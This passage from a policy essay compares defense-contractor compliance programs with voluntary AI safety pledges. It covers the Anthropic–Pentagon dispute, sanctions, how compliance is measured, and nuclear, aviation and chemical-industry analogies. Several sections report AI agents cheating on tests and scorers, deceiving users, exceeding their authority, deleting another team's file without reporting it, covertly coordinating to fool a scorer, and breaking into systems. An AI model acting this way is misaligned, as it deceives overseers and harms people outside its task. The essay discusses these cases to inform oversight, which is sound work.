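Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The technology trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

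The courts have split because the department used two separate legal grounds. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it unlawful retaliation. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on supply chain security, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

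Few people would have questioned the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude. The dispute is mostly about its decision to label Anthropic a security risk and restrict other contractors' use of Claude. The department has a serious reason for doing this, because a model in a contractor's system could fail the military just as one in the military's own systems could. But Anthropic got less protection than a contractor facing debarment for fraud, who would normally have 30 days to respond before a final decision.

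The case also complicates the idea that the government can't punish a supplier it needs. The government excluded a leading AI company at a time when it had contracts with three competitors. It allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that doing without it was not easy.

Suspension pushes a contractor to control itself more strictly, since better controls are how it gets back in. Anthropic's most obvious way back was to drop two limits on how customers could use its models. This pressure to loosen restrictions is the main concern for a voluntary safety scheme. Whether or not those limits were wise, other AI companies now know they can lose the Pentagon's business by keeping a restriction. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Anthropic and the other signatories joined President Trump in a safety accord. The same government was asking AI companies to restrain themselves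 while excluding Anthropic over restraints the company had chosen.

Even before this, suppliers had reason to fear displeasing the government. Canayaz, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2018), in *Choose Your Battles Wisely*, found that firms that successfully challenged an agency's handling of a contract later received fewer and less valuable contracts and faced more cancellations.

### Sanctions the government would actually use

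A threat of exclusion does little if the supplier knows that the agency can't manage without it. Smaller penalties can be more effective because the agency can impose them and keep working. McLaughlin and Rowe propose three alternatives to fines: a risk multiplier on a company's future bids, a price reduction on current work, and a compulsory plan with extra reviews and controls. Those ideas don't depend on their regression, and together with the Boeing case they suggest a range of penalties for the AI company that reused old results instead of testing its new model for help with biological weapons:

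| Sanction | How it could work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | The company pays an outside assessor to rerun the tests and report to the agency for two years | The company stops cooperating and the agency has no stronger penalty ready |
| Price reduction | The agency pays 10 percent less until the assessor is satisfied | The company is the only bidder and raises its next price to compensate |
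| Freeze on new models | Agencies keep the models they already use but can't adopt the company's next one | The next model is far better than anything else available |
| Loss of the next order | Part of the next contract goes to a competitor, as with Boeing's seven launches | There is no adequate competitor |
| Exclusion of individuals | The executive who approved the false test report can't work on government contracts | Nobody can establish who was responsible |
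| Exclusion of the company | The company gets no new contracts | The government can't replace it |

The freeze on new models looks the most promising for AI. It would not interrupt the agency's work, but it would delay government sales of the product the company most wants to sell. It also fits the offense, because a company that skipped a test on one model has given the government reason to doubt its tests on the next. An agency would need an exception for security fixes, which can be urgent.

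The risk multiplier works only when companies compete for the contract. Suppose a company with a recent violation bids $100 million and a rival bids $104 million. If the agency adds 5 percent to the first bid for comparison, that bid counts as $105 million and the rival wins. Without a rival, the multiplier doesn't change who wins. Individual penalties avoid this problem because a company can usually replace an executive, even if it is the government's only supplier.

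Agencies can also make the threat of exclusion more credible before they need it. They could keep a second supplier under contract, require software that works with more than one company's models, and practice switching once a year. This costs money, and a second supplier may be worse than the first. But an agency that has never tried to switch can't know how much it depends on its supplier, and the supplier may have a better idea of this than the agency does.

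The Anthropic dispute suggests two further safeguards. A scheme should list in advance the violations that can lead to each penalty, and an official who doesn't manage the agency's AI contracts should make the decision after hearing from the company. The scheme should also protect a company from penalties for keeping a limit stricter than the scheme requires. The Pentagon might reasonably object that this would shield a supplier whose limits endanger a mission, so the rule should still let the Pentagon buy from someone else and exclude a product that the company has secretly altered.

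## Measuring whether compliance programs reduce misconduct

Fines, suspensions and corrective plans push companies to adopt compliance programs, which is worthwhile only if the programs reduce misconduct. Nobody seems to have properly measured whether they do at defense contractors. Research on companies in general suggests that some programs help a little, while others exist mostly for show. AI companies could produce much better evidence, but they would have to start recording it before their pledges take effect.

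### Why recorded cases mislead

The number of violations on a company's books depends on how many people commit and how many the company finds:

*recorded cases = actual violations × share detected*

A good program should reduce violations and also detect a larger share of them, and these effects can cancel out. Take a contractor whose employees commit 100 violations a year:

| Program | Actual violations | Share detected | Recorded cases |
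|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Halves violations and doubles detection | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Only doubles detection | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Cosmetic, and discourages employees from reporting | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The best of these programs appears to have had no effect on misconduct, while the worst appears to have halved it. Because apparent effects can be this misleading, the rise in contractors' disclosures to the Pentagon is also hard to interpret.

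Comparing companies that have programs with companies that don't can also mislead, because most companies choose whether to adopt one. Programs will look more effective than they are if honest managers are more likely to adopt them, and less effective if companies adopt them after a scandal. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, Soltes (2018) counts 530 organizations that US courts ordered to create programs between 2002 and 2016, all of which had just been convicted. A company that starts a program after its worst year will also probably have less misconduct the next year, with or without the program. Many contractors signed the Defense Industry Initiative (DII) after such a year.

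The spread of programs is therefore weak evidence of their effect, and so are most of the figures that companies collect. Many firms judge their ethics training by the share of employees who complete it, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in the final exam. He cites a survey of compliance officers in which 70 percent of firms tried to measure the impact of their programs, but only half of those, or about a third of all the firms, were reasonably confident that they were doing it correctly.

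### Why companies rarely test their programs

Companies have a sensible reason to avoid testing whether their compliance programs work, since prosecutors or private plaintiffs could use a frank evaluation against them. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) call this the compliance trap in *Testing Compliance*. Compliance staff may also have to admit that they wasted money. Garrett and Mitchell found that almost all Fortune 100 companies publicly described an extensive compliance program, but few mentioned any systematic effort to assess its effects.

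Regulators can also help keep evidence about compliance programs secret. Siemens, the German engineering company, paid more than $1.4 billion in bribes around the world before it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2008. It agreed to four years of supervision by outside monitors, who assessed its new anti-bribery program and reported on it annually. When journalists sued for the monitors' reports, the Justice Department opposed their release. It argued, reasonably, that monitors need people to speak candidly. But it also endorsed Siemens's argument that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program. The government wants other companies to prevent bribery, so it should have been glad to share that information.

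### The missing study of defense contractors

No published study seems to compare DII signatories with similar contractors that didn't sign. Such a study would be hard to do now because virtually all of the 25 largest contractors belonged by 1996, leaving few comparable outsiders. Researchers could instead compare early signatories with firms that joined later, if they could establish the joining dates. They would also need to count violations that government auditors found independently.

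The industry's surveys don't fill this gap. In 1985 the Ethics Resource Center asked contractors about their codes, and in 1996 the DII asked ethics directors about their jobs. Neither asked ordinary employees how often they had seen false time cards or inflated prices. Without such answers from before the 1986 pledge, a later survey of defense employees can't show what it changed.

The chemical industry is a closer comparison than anything from defense. Its US trade association adopted the Responsible Care pledge in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. The program then had no outside checks and no real penalty for poor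 performers, so a company with a poor record could join and benefit from the other members' reputation.

This is discouraging for the DII, which had also dropped its outside check by the mid-1990s. But contractors faced suspension, whistleblower suits and a customer with its own auditors, which may have led them to take their promises more seriously. Pollution is also a different problem from fraud. And the plants reported their own emissions, so members may have looked worse partly because they reported more honestly.

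### What studies of other companies found

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) tested the sentencing guidelines' assumption that compliance programs reduce misconduct. They compared features of companies' ethics programs with recorded violations of workplace safety law, and did not find that the programs reduced violations. Among the other company characteristics, only falling profits were clearly associated with more violations. Soltes cites the study as evidence that many programs serve as window dressing.

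Safety violations are a useful measure because government inspectors find many of them without the company's help. But an ethics program focused on bribery or false billing might work well without reducing safety violations such as missing machine guards. The study also compared companies that had chosen their own programs, so it can't rule out that firms with worse safety problems invested more in ethics.

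Alexander, Arlen and Cohen (1999) examined whether crimes that ended in conviction became shorter after the sentencing guidelines, as they should have if the guidelines had led companies to find and report crimes sooner. Arlen reports that the duration of crimes by publicly held firms did not change, which she reads as a sign that the guidelines had little effect on detection and reporting.

Duration is a clever measure because it doesn't depend on counting cases. But like the sentencing data, the sample leaves out companies that caught a fraud early, reported it and avoided conviction. The crimes of companies with poor controls would remain, and their average length might not change. The study also came early, so some of the crimes sentenced in the 1990s must have begun before companies had responded to the guidelines.

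Environmental research gives more encouraging results, but only under certain conditions. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

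That finding raises doubts about both the DII and the AI pledges. Contractors signed under a threat of government action, and the companies with the worst records had the most need to sign. The finding also suggests that regulators shouldn't reduce their inspections just because a company has made a promise.

Coglianese and Nash reviewed the research across fields such as the environment, workplace safety, finance and aviation in *Compliance Management Systems* (2021). They found that firms with certain types of compliance systems had fewer violations and managed risk better, but that the effects were "rather modest". Good results also required suitable management attitudes and culture, and adequate information technology.

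This is probably the best available summary for companies in general. It doesn't show that the average defense contractor's program worked, and a modest average effect could easily come from a few excellent programs and many useless ones.

### Who benefits from cosmetic compliance?

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, thinks that useless programs are a predictable result of the law. Many fields of US law, including employment, environmental and securities law, reduce a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" program. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

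1. Courts and regulators can't observe the violations that a program prevented.
2. They therefore judge it by things they can see, such as a code, a training course and a hotline.
3. A company can buy these without changing how it sets sales targets or promotes managers.
4. Its liability falls, although its employees break the law as often as before.

The public then gets less deterrence, and companies spend money on programs that don't work. The DII's questionnaire, which every signatory passed, fits this account well.

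Krawiec is more persuasive about the incentives than about the evidence that programs fail to deter misconduct. Studies that count recorded violations can underrate programs that detect more of them. Courts have also almost never granted the leniency she worries about in criminal sentencing. Prosecutors have been more lenient, though not consistently. *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (Stucke 2014) describes how the Justice Department treated Bridgestone, a tire maker that had fixed prices and bribed foreign officials. The department made Bridgestone repair its anti-bribery program but not its antitrust program, because antitrust prosecutors at the time gave compliance programs little weight.

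Even supporters of compliance programs admit that their success is hard to demonstrate. In Ethical Systems' *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance*, the lawyer Jeffrey Kaplan instead points out that governments around the world have copied the American approach, which he thinks they would not have done if the results were poor. This is weak evidence, because governments often copy each other's untested policies. He makes a better point when he asks whether anyone would prefer companies that don't protect whistleblowers or try to prevent bribery, since few people would. But a regulator deciding how much leniency to give a particular program needs to know more than that it is better than nothing.

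### The case for culture

One reply to the skeptics is that they treat very different programs as if they were the same. Treviño, Weaver, Gibson and Toffler (1999) surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. They found that a program's formal features mattered less than whether the company acted on its policies, treated employees fairly and had leaders who took ethics seriously. Results were worst where employees thought the program existed to protect top management from blame, or where the company expected unquestioning obedience.

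Later employee surveys suggest the same. ECI, the association of ethics officers that published the *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2018), has surveyed employees since 1994. Its surveys found that top managers and supervisors are the main influences on a company's culture, and that top and middle managers commit the most misconduct. According to JD Supra's *Measuring the Impact of Ethics and Compliance Programs*, ECI concluded that companies have less misconduct and more reporting of it when their programs don't exist only on paper.

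Employees can reveal misconduct that never reaches the company's records, so these surveys avoid part of the detection problem. But the same employee rates the culture and reports the misconduct, and someone who likes the company may overrate its culture and underreport its misconduct. The association that runs the surveys also earns its income by promoting ethics programs, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

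Stucke thinks financial rewards can make matters worse by encouraging managers to treat compliance as a cheap insurance policy. He wants companies to pursue an ethical culture for its own sake, though he concedes he has no definitive evidence that this would work across firms. Martinez (2026) similarly argues in *Purpose-Driven Compliance* that firms should set themselves higher goals, since enforcers accept imperfect compliance.

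*Cultures of Compliance* (Langevoort, 2016) explains why corporate culture is hard to change through speeches from the top and appeals to ethics. An integrity video is unlikely to change much if a manager's bonus depends on shipping by Friday. An outsider who hears that a company has a strong safety culture should therefore ask how it pays and promotes people, and whom it has disciplined.

David Hess, who reviewed the research in 2016, recommends that companies regularly survey employees about the ethical climate. An AI self-governance scheme could give staff at every member company the same anonymous survey each year, including a question on whether they could delay a launch over a failed safety test without harming their careers. An outside body would need to run the survey, since employees may not trust their own company to keep their answers anonymous.

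### What an AI scheme should record from the start

The 2023 White House commitments had no baseline to measure progress against. A new scheme can establish one by collecting at least six months of data before its rules take effect. The data should cover the behavior of AI agents and the conduct of the people who build and test them.

| Measure | What to record | How a company could make it look better |
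|---|---|---|
| Baseline incident rate | Incidents per million agent tasks, and safety tests skipped or altered per 100 required | Define incidents narrowly, or look less hard |
| Near misses | Events that a safeguard or luck stopped before they did harm, graded by how bad they could have been | Record serious incidents as near misses |
| Unannounced tests | Share of planted violations that monitors or staff catch and report | Plant easy ones, or warn the staff |
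| Time to correction | Days from the first occurrence to detection, and from detection to a fix that passes a retest | Start the clock late, or close the case before the fix works |

A complaint count can't show how often agents misbehave without a count of the tasks they performed. The Reward Hacking in the Wild project has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents, and the project's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classes 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble. If twice as many people used agents next year, complaints could double even if the agents behaved no worse.

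METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a good model for measuring near misses because it grades incidents by severity. In 25 of them, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring, if used, could have caught every case, which a count of harmful outcomes alone would not show.

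Unannounced tests are the most valuable item in the table because they help with the detection problem directly. Suppose an AI company's testers plant 40 harmless violations in a year, such as an agent opening a file it has no permission to read, or a safety report that reuses an old result. Monitors and staff catch 10, or 25 percent, and they also find 12 real violations. The company can then estimate:

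*actual violations ≈ 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48*

If the next year's figures are 50 percent and 12, the estimate falls to 24. The recorded count hasn't changed, but the company now has some reason to think that violations have halved.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 planted violations. The true detection rate in the first year could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent, which puts the number of real violations between about 30 and 85. People who break rules deliberately also hide it better than testers do, so the true number is probably toward the high end of that range or above it. Even so, the estimate is more useful than a count that can't distinguish a good program from a bad one.

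Realistic internal tests have a precedent at Intel. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (Haugh, 2017) recounts how the chip maker imitated aggressive regulators by searching its own business for evidence of antitrust violations. Admirers credited this with keeping Intel out of the kind of litigation that Microsoft faced. Intel later faced antitrust cases of its own, so the method doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid them.

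A company could also run an experiment. For example, if it has 20 research teams, it could introduce a new control in ten randomly chosen teams six months before the others, and plant the same violations in all 20. Choosing the teams at random would deal with the selection problem, which no study of defense contractors has done.

Experiments on the agents themselves are easier still. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. A company would want to know about these effects before relying on a written rule.

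Companies will worry, with some justification, that these records could end up in court. Garrett and Mitchell propose that the law require companies to report their efforts to test their programs, but protect the test data and bar plaintiffs from using the required reports in litigation. A voluntary scheme can't create that protection by itself. Any law that does should cover only the tests, so that a company can't hide a real incident by labeling it program evaluation.

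### What Gray Swan's tracker can and can't measure

An outside measure of results already exists for one kind of misbehavior, reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of properly doing the task. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

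OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. Small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large for chance to explain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a margin of error of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs.

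Gray Swan chooses the tests, keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes the results by name. The Defense Industry Initiative (DII) never had anything comparable. An AI self-governance scheme could use the scores to check whether each company's new models cheat less than its old ones on the same tasks.

Gray Swan isn't entirely independent of the industry. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter has chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. None of this is evidence of bias, but a second organization should repeat the tests before anyone attaches rewards or penalties to the scores.

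Misconduct by AI models is also hard to detect. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of the successful attempts on one cybersecurity benchmark, while an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found it in only 0.3 percent of the logs. The two audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. NIST also warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not how often the models cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

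A more basic limit is that the tracker tests models rather than the companies that make them. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated about eight times as often. Readers can't tell from a low score whether the developer ran the tests its safety framework required, protected the model's weights, reported its incidents or listened to an employee who objected to the launch.

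The tracker also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool a test's automatic scorer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that Anthropic's agents also broke into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. To learn whether a company monitors its unreleased models, and how quickly it acts on what it finds, an assessor needs the company's records and enough access to check them.

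## Where AI companies differ from defense contractors

The defense record is a useful guide for AI companies only if the two industries are alike in the ways that matter. Six differences together make penalties after the fact less useful for AI companies than they were in defense, and make early disclosure and outside checks more important.

### Promises to obey the law

In 1986, contractors mostly promised to stop breaking existing laws. Billing the Air Force for hours nobody had worked was a crime before anyone signed the DII, and an auditor could recognize it. AI companies often promise to meet standards that nobody has settled. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), adds that companies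 often test for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a model is safe or reliable.

The mandatory disclosure rule is harder to copy for AI companies because it requires contractors to report credible evidence of certain crimes, which other laws define. An AI company whose biology tests are too easy may not have broken any rule, so it has nothing to report. But presenting an old model's results as new is dishonest under any standard. A disclosure duty could cover false reports and skipped steps today, while experts would need to review tests that a company ran honestly but badly.

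The case for precise commitments is stronger for AI companies than it was for defense contractors. A contractor had to obey the law on pricing even if its ethics code left out defective pricing, but an AI company may face no other rule on a risk that its framework leaves out.

### Harm that money can't repair

A contractor that overcharged by $1 million can pay back three times as much. No payment can undo deaths from an engineered pandemic, and the damage could also exceed what a company could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but that it might bankrupt many AI startups. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which has grown a great deal since.

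Suppose a company can pay at most $50 billion, and its next model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the expected liability is much smaller:

*0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million*

A company that considered only its liability would not spend $60 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth more than eight times that amount.

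Trout nevertheless concluded that inability to pay isn't the main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman or Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If that is right, larger fines would not help much either.

Fines and debarment are therefore weak protection against the worst AI harms, though they can still deter ordinary, repairable ones. Penalties for a skipped test or a missing safeguard look more valuable, because the company can afford to pay them and they can come before anyone gets hurt.

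Defense offers a partial precedent because some contractor fraud risked more than financial harm. An untested missile part can kill someone. Contractors voluntarily disclosed some cases of product substitution, but nobody knows how many they withheld.

### One buyer or many

The Pentagon was the contractors' dominant customer, and its auditors could examine their records. AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, few of whom can inspect the companies or their systems. Trout notes that even business customers struggle to evaluate AI systems, which are complex and change quickly. A well-informed customer also has little reason to pay extra for a model that can't help a stranger build a weapon.

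Losing government contracts threatens a smaller share of an AI company's income than of a defense contractor's. But this independence can protect safety, because a company with many customers can afford to refuse when one demands that it drop a restriction, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

Outside checking matters more for AI companies because no customer has the audit rights that the Pentagon has over its contractors. The companies have to grant such rights in a pledge, or an insurer or large investor has to demand them by contract.

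### Misconduct that nobody chose

Fraud requires someone who decides to deceive, and most of a compliance program is designed to deter or expose that person. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently no employee had told them to, so there was no guilty colleague to report. The legal tools also fit such a case badly, because the False Claims Act applies to companies that act knowingly and the culpability score rises when managers take part in a crime.

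People still made the decisions about the model, such as OpenAI's choice not to monitor it. A compliance program can control such decisions, for example by requiring a named officer to approve any unmonitored training or testing.

AI companies can also test a model in ways that contractors could not test an employee, by putting it in the same tempting situation thousands of times and changing one instruction at a time. The results are imperfect because a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. Even so, monitoring, planted violations and records of near misses should be more useful for controlling models than codes of conduct and hotlines. Aviation and nuclear power are better guides here than defense fraud because they have long dealt with unintended failures.

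### Years against months

If a disclosure case about an AI model took as long as the Pentagon's did, the company would probably have replaced the model by the time the case closed. The Pentagon's closed disclosure cases took an average of 2.8 years. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), OpenAI used 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as it had used for GPT-2, released in 2019. At that average pace, the computing power used to train the largest models would grow about 600-fold in 2.8 years. If the next 10,000-fold increase takes until 2030, it would still grow about 40-fold in that time.

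Even a strong regulator can be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a cybersecurity rule for power plants in March 2009 and finished inspecting the plants' full implementation in 2021, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. That schedule is tolerable for reactors because they change slowly, but AI models change too quickly for it.

An AI scheme should set disclosure deadlines in days and require a new check for each major model. A check every three years, like the DII's after 1992, could miss several generations of models. The scheme would also need the staff that the Pentagon's program lacked.

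### Competitors abroad

General Dynamics could adopt a strict ethics code without risk of losing its submarine work to a foreign shipyard. AI customers, however, can often switch to Chinese or French models, some of which are free to download. DeepSeek and Mistral both failed the Future of Life Institute's July index. A demanding American pledge could therefore send business to companies that promise less. This weakens the case for relying on signatories to pressure one another, as the DII's fifth principle did.

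This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country's companies. It is much weaker against a hotline, an outside assessor or a 15-day disclosure deadline, which probably cost too little to affect who leads the industry.

People in other countries also have a stake in American pledges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies decide what their own safety policies cover and then apply them identically everywhere, regardless of what local governments prefer. International inspection is possible in principle. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out rigorous inspections to monitor the worldwide ban on those weapons, but it does so under a treaty, which a company pledge cannot create.

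### Why the comparison still helps

The DII's main weaknesses were that its members wrote the questions, chose their own checkers and let a committee of their own executives relax the check. These weaknesses had little to do with weapons or time cards, so AI companies could make all of the same mistakes.

Both industries are concentrated, and only six companies signed the 2026 accord. Such a small group can agree on rules quickly and monitor one another, but it can also settle on a weak standard that suits all its members.

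The government lacks the staff to police either industry without the companies' help. The shortage may be worse for AI, because a regulator must compete for researchers with companies that can pay far more. In both industries, companies made their promises while lawmakers and officials were considering stricter rules, so their enthusiasm for self-governance may fade if stricter rules become less likely.

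The closest similarity is that oversight depends on insiders. Operation Ill Wind began with a tip from a contractor's employee. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares several kinds of AI governance and finds that the companies' voluntary commitments have both the largest gap in capability and the weakest institutions.

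The lessons about who controls a self-governance scheme, who checks it and who can raise concerns therefore apply well to AI companies, but the lessons about fines and lost contracts need much more adjustment.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023. They think industry groups have been key to improving safety in both industries.

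After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, US plant owners realized that one careless company could ruin the whole industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but it also has two kinds of leverage that the DII lacked:

- **Insurance:** The industry's mutual insurer, which the plant owners own together, sells policies only to INPO members. It uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money even if it has broken no law.
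- **A regulator with power over licenses:** INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, as King and Lenox recount. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The nuclear industry oversees INPO but gave it ample authority to press individual members to change, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Defense industry executives ran the DII too, so industry control alone can't explain why the DII dropped its outside check. The nuclear industry's insurer and regulator may have made it harder for nuclear executives to do the same.

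Insurance was not enough by itself. Nuclear plant operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and since 1975 the law had also required each of them to help cover the excess losses from a major accident at any other plant. Even so, the owners did not create an effective body to police one another until after the accident.

King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), attribute its success partly to the small number of companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to punish. Frontier AI clearly shares only the first of these advantages. OpenAI would have good reason to worry about what an inspector from Anthropic might learn, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors. It would also need legal advice, because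 antitrust law restricts how competitors can penalize each other.

Insurance would be harder to adapt. The nuclear mutual covers damage to its members' own plants, which a reactor accident is likely to wreck. An AI accident might instead hurt strangers and leave the developer's computers intact. Trout favors a legal requirement for catastrophe insurance that would encourage a similar AI mutual. He also thinks the Frontier Model Forum is still very far from resembling INPO.

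Even INPO's admirers have not treated it as a replacement for regulation. A presidential commission recommended a similar body for the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, had said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

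### Shared incident reports in aviation

Aviation's most useful practice for AI is routinely sharing information about what went wrong. European law requires people in the industry to report safety occurrences, and companies and authorities share the information. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules, which makes it easier for pilots to be frank.

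The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes safe flying to shared data and an understanding that airlines don't compete on safety. The DII had a weaker version of this cooperation. Its members exchanged best practices at a yearly forum, but they had no common database of violations and near misses.

Such a database would suit AI companies well, particularly for behavior that nobody intended. If one company's agents find a way around its monitoring, another company's agents may find it too. Airlines can apply each other's findings more directly because many of them fly the same types of aircraft. AI companies have different models, but their training methods are similar enough for many warnings to be useful. Reports about security flaws would have to stay confidential until the companies had fixed them.

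### Expulsion and audits in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program closely resembled the DII. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies assessed themselves, and their chief executives signed the results. The trade association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members cut toxic emissions no faster than other companies, and companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong.

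Later research found that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically equivalent plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent, though a different method gave a reduction of only 0.66.

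This may be because an accident damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, AI pledges will work best where a failure also hurts the company, such as the theft of its models, and worst where it mostly harms outsiders.

From 2005 the program required a check by an outside party, which the DII had given up. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result may also partly reflect the auditors' task, which is to confirm that companies have implemented the program's requirements, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. The DII's accountants did something similar. In Tuck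 School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King is more positive, citing evidence that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. But he also credits his own research with prompting the reforms, so he isn't a neutral judge of them.

Researchers could study the effects of Responsible Care because many chemical companies stayed out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their preprint *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all firms in other concentrated industries join such programs at about the same time, which makes the effects hard to identify. That problem affects the DII and INPO, and will affect any pledge that all the leading AI companies sign on the same day.

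Responsible Care did help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, but less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Yet members' plants polluted more than comparable plants during much of that period. If public trust in AI companies recovers after a pledge, that will be poor evidence that they have become safer.

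## A worked assessment of the 2026 White House accord

The White House accord covers much of what defense contractors promised in 1986, including internal controls, outside checks and oversight by directors. It leaves out the contractors' promise to report their own violations to the government, and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Its first deadlines fall on December 31, 2026, so one can judge only its design so far.

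### What the companies agreed to

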